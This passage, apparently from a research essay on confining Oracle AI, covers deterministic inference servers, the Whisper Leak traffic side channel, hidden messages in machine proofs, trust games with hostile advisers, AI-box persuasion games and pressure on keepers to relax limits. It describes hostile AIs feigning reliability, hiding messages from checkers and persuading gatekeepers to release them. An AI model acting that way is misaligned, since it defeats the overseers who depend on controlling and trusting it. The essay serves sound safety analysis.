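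Rewriting the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance, made all 1,000 answers identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new routines and 42 with an improved version.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, soon offered deterministic modes of this kind. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) likewise identifies varying batch sizes as the largest cause of the differences. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 34% in SGLang's mode.

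Later measurements often showed larger slowdowns. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of a server's eleven requests needed a reproducible answer, but the deterministic mode slowed all eleven and cut total output by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why people use such modes mostly for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) found that output fell by up to 74%.

Both papers offer more efficient methods. LLM-42 generates text at normal speed, then checks it and redoes the parts that fail, but only for requests that need it. Most fast routines give a request the same result wherever it stands in a batch, provided the batch keeps the same shape, so CoRun keeps the fast routines and pads batches to standard shapes.

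By November 2026 the slowdown had become small in some settings. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, observed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the software chooses among these routines according to the load. They fixed the few values that determine this choice. On two open models, their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. The operator has to tune it to the expected traffic, and settings meant for another kind of traffic can make it about four times slower.

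The deterministic modes are also not fully deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the batch size, how servers split up prompts, and how they reused earlier work. One SGLang configuration passed every test of batch size on a Llama model. But when the server processed a finished text all at once instead of generating it token by token, the numbers used to choose tokens matched exactly in only 3 of 384 comparisons. On a small Google model, all four deterministic configurations failed some tests of every kind.

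Qin and colleagues built their own server, with a computer-checked proof that the same prompt and starting settings always produce exactly the same numbers. The server passed all 5,488 of their comparisons. It generates text faster than vLLM's deterministic modes, but more slowly than SGLang's or either program's ordinary mode. The proof assumes that some components work correctly, such as the compiler that turns the server's routines into machine instructions.

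Most of this work aims to make tests repeatable and to stabilize training, and none of it controls when an answer arrives. The property that Qin and colleagues proved ignores steps in which a request produces no output, and it does not require the request to finish. A server could satisfy it while taking two seconds to answer a prompt on Monday and twenty seconds to answer the same prompt on Tuesday.

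### What encrypted traffic gives away

Load and the reuse of earlier work affect running times as well as answers. Longer answers also take more time, and many services use a shortcut that produces easy passages faster than hard ones. Encryption does not hide these differences from someone watching a user's internet connection.

Chat services make the observer's task easier by streaming answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Each encrypted message is longer than the text inside it by a constant amount, so the observer can learn the size of each piece of text as well as when it was sent. Earlier researchers had used the sizes to reconstruct parts of answers. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked whether sizes and times together reveal what a conversation is about.

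The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Then they trained programs to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic alone, and tested them on phrasings they had left out of the training.

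They scored the programs on a scale that reflects both how many target conversations a program finds and how many of its alarms are correct. A perfect program scores 100%, and the paper treats 50% as the result of random guessing. For 17 of the 28 models, the best program scored above 97%. (The paper's text says 98%, but its results table shows only 12 models above that figure.) Programs that saw only the sizes averaged between 93% and 97%, depending on their design, while those that saw only the times averaged around 71%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, as it sent about 18 tokens at once and revealed more through its timing.

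Across a whole network, a much smaller share of conversations would concern the target topic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case where the share is one in 10,000. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms, and for eight of those models, half.

These projections are uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with a test on only about 2,340 unrelated conversations. In a test that small, one false alarm would lower the projected share of correct alarms from 100% to about 10% for an observer trying to find half the targets. A test of that size cannot show that false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000. Microsoft also cautions in *Whisper Leak* (2025), its own account of the study, that the figures are projections limited by the amount of data. However, the programs improved as the researchers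 trained them on more traffic, and a government could collect far more.

Because this side channel has no deliberate sender, the results are little help in estimating how much an AI could send if it controlled its own pace. They do show that the path exists in ordinary commercial services, and that even a very small leak can be harmful. The observer learns only whether or not a conversation is about the topic. If one conversation in 10,000 is, that yes-or-no answer has an entropy of about 0.0015 bits, but it may be enough to get someone arrested for asking about protests under a repressive government.

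McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined to act or never replied. All the measurements predate these changes, so they do not describe how the services work now.

OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, adds a random amount of meaningless text to each message to hide its length. Mistral's fix has a similar effect. In a test on a Microsoft-hosted model, this padding lowered one program's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical, but padding does not hide the timing of the messages.

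Two other remedies had similar effects on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that proved unusually hard to protect. Sending five tokens at a time reduced the score from 98.2% to 94.8%, though this removed most of the risk for most models. Adding dummy messages at random moments reduced the score from 98.1% to 93.3%. This remedy typically doubles or triples the traffic.

Messages of equal size sent at a constant rate would protect users better than any of these. McDonald and Bar Or preferred dummy messages because a constant rate would delay the text. Users can get part of the benefit by turning streaming off where the service allows it, as Microsoft suggests. An observer then sees one message with one size and one arrival time, but the user has to wait for the whole answer before reading any of it.

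## Would a yes-or-no AI be useful, and would its keepers hold to the limit?

Few people would pay for a chat service that answered everything with "yes" or "no". A laboratory might still want such an AI if a few answers could settle a valuable question and people could check the result.

### What a few answers can buy

In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked readers what they would ask a genie that answers "NP" questions, meaning questions whose answers are easy to check once found. One of his examples is what happened to Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, and where to find the remains that would verify the answer.

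A yes-or-no Oracle could help with the location. The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres. If the keepers number every square kilometre, 29 answers can single out one, because 2²⁹ is about 537 million. The keepers can then send a ship to look. If the Oracle lied, they have wasted one voyage, which costs far less than searching the whole ocean.

Sometimes a single bit is enough, as in Yampolskiy's cancer question, where the answer saves eighteen months on average. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask Oracles. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, two entrants shared the prize for the low-bandwidth design. Wei Dai suggested using it to predict crime, and William_S suggested using it to critique plans. For example, keepers could submit a plan with 32 numbered steps and ask which step is weakest. The answer takes five bits, and they can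 then judge that step for themselves.

In these examples the keepers already have a list of possible answers, but nobody has a list of all the ways to build a better battery. A 1,000-word description of a new design, at roughly ten bits a word, would take 10,000 answers, or nearly 14 months at one an hour. Errors also add up. If each answer has a 99% chance of being right, there is about a 75% chance that all 29 answers about the wreck are right, but the battery design will contain about 100 wrong bits.

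The keepers also have to know what to ask. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky asked why an Oracle would need human questioners if it knew what they ought to ask, and whether it would care enough about the consequences of its answers to warn people. A yes-or-no Oracle could not give a warning even if it did care. If the keepers ask only whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, they could get a truthful "yes" and not learn that the drug also damages the liver.

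A yes-or-no answer also comes without reasons. One entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed asking whether it is possible to create a safe superintelligent AI. A "yes" might encourage researchers but would not tell them how to do it. If the answer were "no", they might give up without having an argument to check for mistakes.

### When the answer is a proof

Mathematics suits a yes-or-no Oracle unusually well, because a program can check a long proof that no person has read. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) suggested mathematical software as a practical starting point for research on Oracles and pointed out that checking a proof often takes much less computation than finding one.

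Computer algebra systems calculate quickly but can mishandle special cases. For the integral of xⁿ, one system gives xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which is undefined when n = −1, where the right answer is ln x. Theorem provers accept only steps that follow from stated axioms, but they are weak at routine algebra. In one example, the theorem prover Isabelle and the algebra system Maple together prove that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards. Isabelle organizes the proof, which goes from each number to the next, and Maple expands (n + 1)⁵.

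Sarma and Hay warn that a more general AI could exploit flaws in such a component to manipulate its users. A program that checks a hostile AI's proofs should therefore either be a theorem prover or have one confirm every algebraic step.

Christiano's filter hides the proof from the user, which Sarma and Hay did not suggest doing. Christiano's example in 2010 was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, the company's AI. Torres (2026) describes it in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. There was no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

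Mathematicians usually need months to check a proof of this importance, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, but this time they needed a day. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that an independent group ran the code through several proof-checking programs, which found every step valid.

Suppose Claude had been confined with a proof checker, and only the word "valid" had come out. If a line of the code averages 40 characters, the proof contains about 5.4 billion bits, any of which a hostile AI might have used for a hidden message, whereas the verdict contains only one. Mathematicians would still have learned that the hypothesis is true, and they could have dropped it as an assumption from every theorem that relies on it.

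They would have lost the chance to check the proof themselves. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed about such proofs:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects each step?

The keepers of a confined AI could answer the first question in advance by writing the formal statement themselves. Their equipment would have to answer the others out of sight, and everyone else would have to trust that equipment. A bug in the checker matters most if the AI is hostile, because the AI would then have a reason to look for one. Keepers could reduce this risk by running several independently written checkers and reporting "valid" only if they all agree.

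A bare verdict would also hide the ideas in the proof. One reader of *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* asked what mathematicians could do with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they could not do by assuming it. Another replied that proofs of hard theorems usually bring deeper and more general results. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, made great progress on the broader modularity conjecture, which mathematicians fully proved a few years later. The ideas in Alpöge's code are not obvious either, and Aaronson expects that extracting them will take years, but mathematicians at least have the code to study.

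A strict yes-or-no limit might even have prevented the discovery. Torres cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, repeatedly guiding it with his expertise. He could not have done this with an AI that only told him whether it had succeeded. The same report contrasts his work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Problems that can be solved that way would suit a confined AI much better.

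### Practising with bad advice

A proof checker can't verify the answers to most questions, so keepers have to decide how far to trust the Oracle. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy, Häggström and Armstrong (2020) proposed studying this problem in chess, which computers already play far better than people.

In their design, a player gets advice from an Oracle that is much better at chess. The Oracle is either friendly and trying to help the player win, or hostile and trying to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of each but not which one is giving the advice. A hostile Oracle is likely enough that always ignoring the advice would be better than always following it, so the advice helps only a player who can tell when to take it.

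Miller and colleagues would train four AIs: the player, the two Oracles and an opponent who does not know that the Oracles exist. The player would choose a move before hearing any advice, then either keep it or switch to the Oracle's suggestion, which would show when the advice made a difference. The main result would be the lowest probability of a friendly Oracle at which the player stops ignoring the advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse than one of 20%. They also wanted to vary the length of the messages and, once the Oracles were trained, to let people take the player's place.

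They expected both Oracles to have a difficult job. A hostile Oracle has to suggest moves that look good to a person but turn out badly several moves later. A friendly Oracle has to avoid excellent moves that look strange, and a hostile one can copy any reassurance the friendly one gives.

The paper proposes games as a way to measure the value of untrusted advice, but it reports no results from playing them. It also includes some simpler games that readers can work out themselves. In one, a prize is behind one of N doors, and only the Oracle knows which. A player who cannot judge the advice should still follow it if the chance that the Oracle is friendly is greater than 1/N. With ten doors and a 20% chance that the Oracle is friendly, following the advice wins 20% of the time and guessing wins 10%.

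For a yes-or-no Oracle, N is only two, so by the same rule the player should follow its advice only if it is more likely to be friendly than hostile. If it is more likely to be hostile, doing the opposite doesn't help, because a hostile Oracle that expects this can mix true and false answers until they are worthless.

Another of their games tests whether an Oracle can earn trust. The player opens two doors, one after the other, and the Oracle gives advice before each. Suppose one door hides $100, another hides $10 and the rest hide nothing. A hostile Oracle would never reveal the $100 to gain the player's trust, because it could then cost the player at most $10. If the Oracle's first advice leads to the $100, the Oracle must be friendly.

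A variant of the game adds a trap that costs the player $1,000 if it is behind the second door opened, and lets the player stop after one door. A hostile Oracle will now reveal the $100 first, so a player who was 90% sure that the Oracle was friendly is still only 90% sure after a good first tip. Following the second tip would lose $91 on average (0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $1,000), so the player should stop.

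### Talking to the gatekeeper

Role-playing games in which one player tries to talk another into releasing an AI began in 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to answer people who were sure that no AI could persuade them. He played the AI in a private text chat, and the other person played the gatekeeper for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay $10 if he failed in the first game and $20 in the second, but both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for much larger stakes, won the first, lost the next two and then stopped.

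The players agreed to reveal nothing except the outcome. Yudkowsky's reason was that people who read the conversation would say they would not have given in. But the secrecy prevents anyone from studying which arguments worked, or judging whether they would work on someone guarding a real AI. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Yampolskiy was harsher, calling the experiments "unscientific and explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement" in *Leakproofing the singularity*. Some of the rules Yudkowsky wrote after the second game support this criticism. The gatekeeper has to keep talking and may not consult anyone. The person playing the AI decides how any test turns out, so if the AI offers a cure for cancer, the cure works.

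Other rules make the AI's task harder. The person playing the AI may not offer real money, and tricking the gatekeeper does not count, even if the trick would have let a real AI escape. The gatekeeper can also refuse without giving a reason.

Tuxedage, a later player, won three games and lost three, and describes two of the losses in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. Each gatekeeper in those two games paid $300 to play. Tuxedage had expected a 90% chance of winning one game and an 85% chance of winning the other, while the gatekeepers had put the chances at 2% and below 1%. After winning, the gatekeepers thought Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% and 90% of the time. Tuxedage refuses to publish the conversations at any price, but the first gatekeeper read the record of the second game and confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

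Together, Yudkowsky and Tuxedage won six of eleven games. Even if the players had been a random sample, this result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 23% to 83%, and they were not random, because they chose one another. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another defeat, but people may be more likely to write about a surprising result. The games do show that some people who felt sure they would refuse changed their minds after a long conversation with another human.

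A yes-or-no limit prevents that kind of conversation. The shorter of Tuxedage's two games was about 13,000 words long. If the AI's side typed half of them, at ten bits a word, it produced about 65,000 bits. An Oracle that gives one yes-or-no answer an hour would need more than seven years to release that much.

### The pressure to widen the answer

The limit protects the keepers from persuasion only while they keep it in place, and they may have good reasons to relax it, such as competition. A reader of *Dreams of Friendliness* argued that restricting what an AI can do makes it less useful to its owner, and that an owner who only takes advice from it would soon fall behind a rival with a different strategy. Another reader replied that if AI researchers can cooperate on safety at all, they can agree to build only Oracles. A third objected that nobody knows in advance which researchers would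 have to agree.

Keepers can also give up the limit in small steps. Each doubling of the number of allowed answers, from two to four or from four to eight, adds only one bit per answer. After ten doublings the Oracle has 2,048 possible answers, and after twenty about two million, far more than anyone will have checked individually. Letting it answer every minute instead of every hour multiplies its output by 60.

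A record of good answers makes each step toward longer ones easier to justify, and after a hundred correct answers, a keeper who still objects will seem unreasonable. But as in the game with the trap, a hostile Oracle would also answer correctly for as long as it expected to gain more later. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that people may come to depend on an Oracle, which would make it hard for them to threaten to switch it off.

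The lack of reasons adds to the pressure to relax the limit. If the Oracle answers "no" when the keepers ask whether a nearly finished vaccine is safe, they will want to know why before they abandon it. The more surprising and important the answer, the more they will want a full explanation, which the limit forbids.

These predictions about people are plausible but have little direct evidence, though the box games offer a hint. Tuxedage's second loss lasted five hours instead of the usual two. The AI can still win for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking, and Tuxedage deliberately made statements that the gatekeeper would find hard to walk away from. The gatekeeper stayed, and by his own account came close to losing.

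One safeguard is to fix all the questions in advance, so that no answer can tempt the keepers to ask for more. This works for the lost aircraft. The keepers number each square kilometre in binary and ask about one digit at a time, starting with "Is the first digit 1?" They can write all 29 questions before they hear any answer. Fixing the questions works less well for research in which each question depends on the last result. The benefit follows from logic alone, but nothing stops the keepers from writing a second list that allows longer answers.

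Automatic enforcement is harder to undo. A release device with a single wire cannot display a sentence, even if someone wants it to. This safeguard has the best evidence, because engineers have already proved properties of much more complicated systems, such as the seL4 kernel. But a proof about the device would not stop its owners from replacing it with one that has more wires. Requiring several people to approve any change might slow them down. Yudkowsky suggested box games against a committee of gatekeepers but left it to others to try them.

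The remaining suggestion is to use the Oracle only briefly. Miller and colleagues thought Oracles would "at best" work for a short time. Christiano hoped this would be enough, because such a capable AI could quickly help its keepers reach a more stable situation. A short period does give the keepers less time to give in to pressure. If they have a 10% chance of abandoning the limit each year, they have a 90% chance of keeping it for one year but only a 35% chance of keeping it for ten.

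But the shorter the period, the more the keepers need from each answer. An Oracle that answers once an hour could locate only about 150 lost aircraft in six months. Christiano suspected that a confined genie could make it far easier to build an AI that is good for humanity, but he left the argument out of his post because he considered the subject too tricky to cover there.
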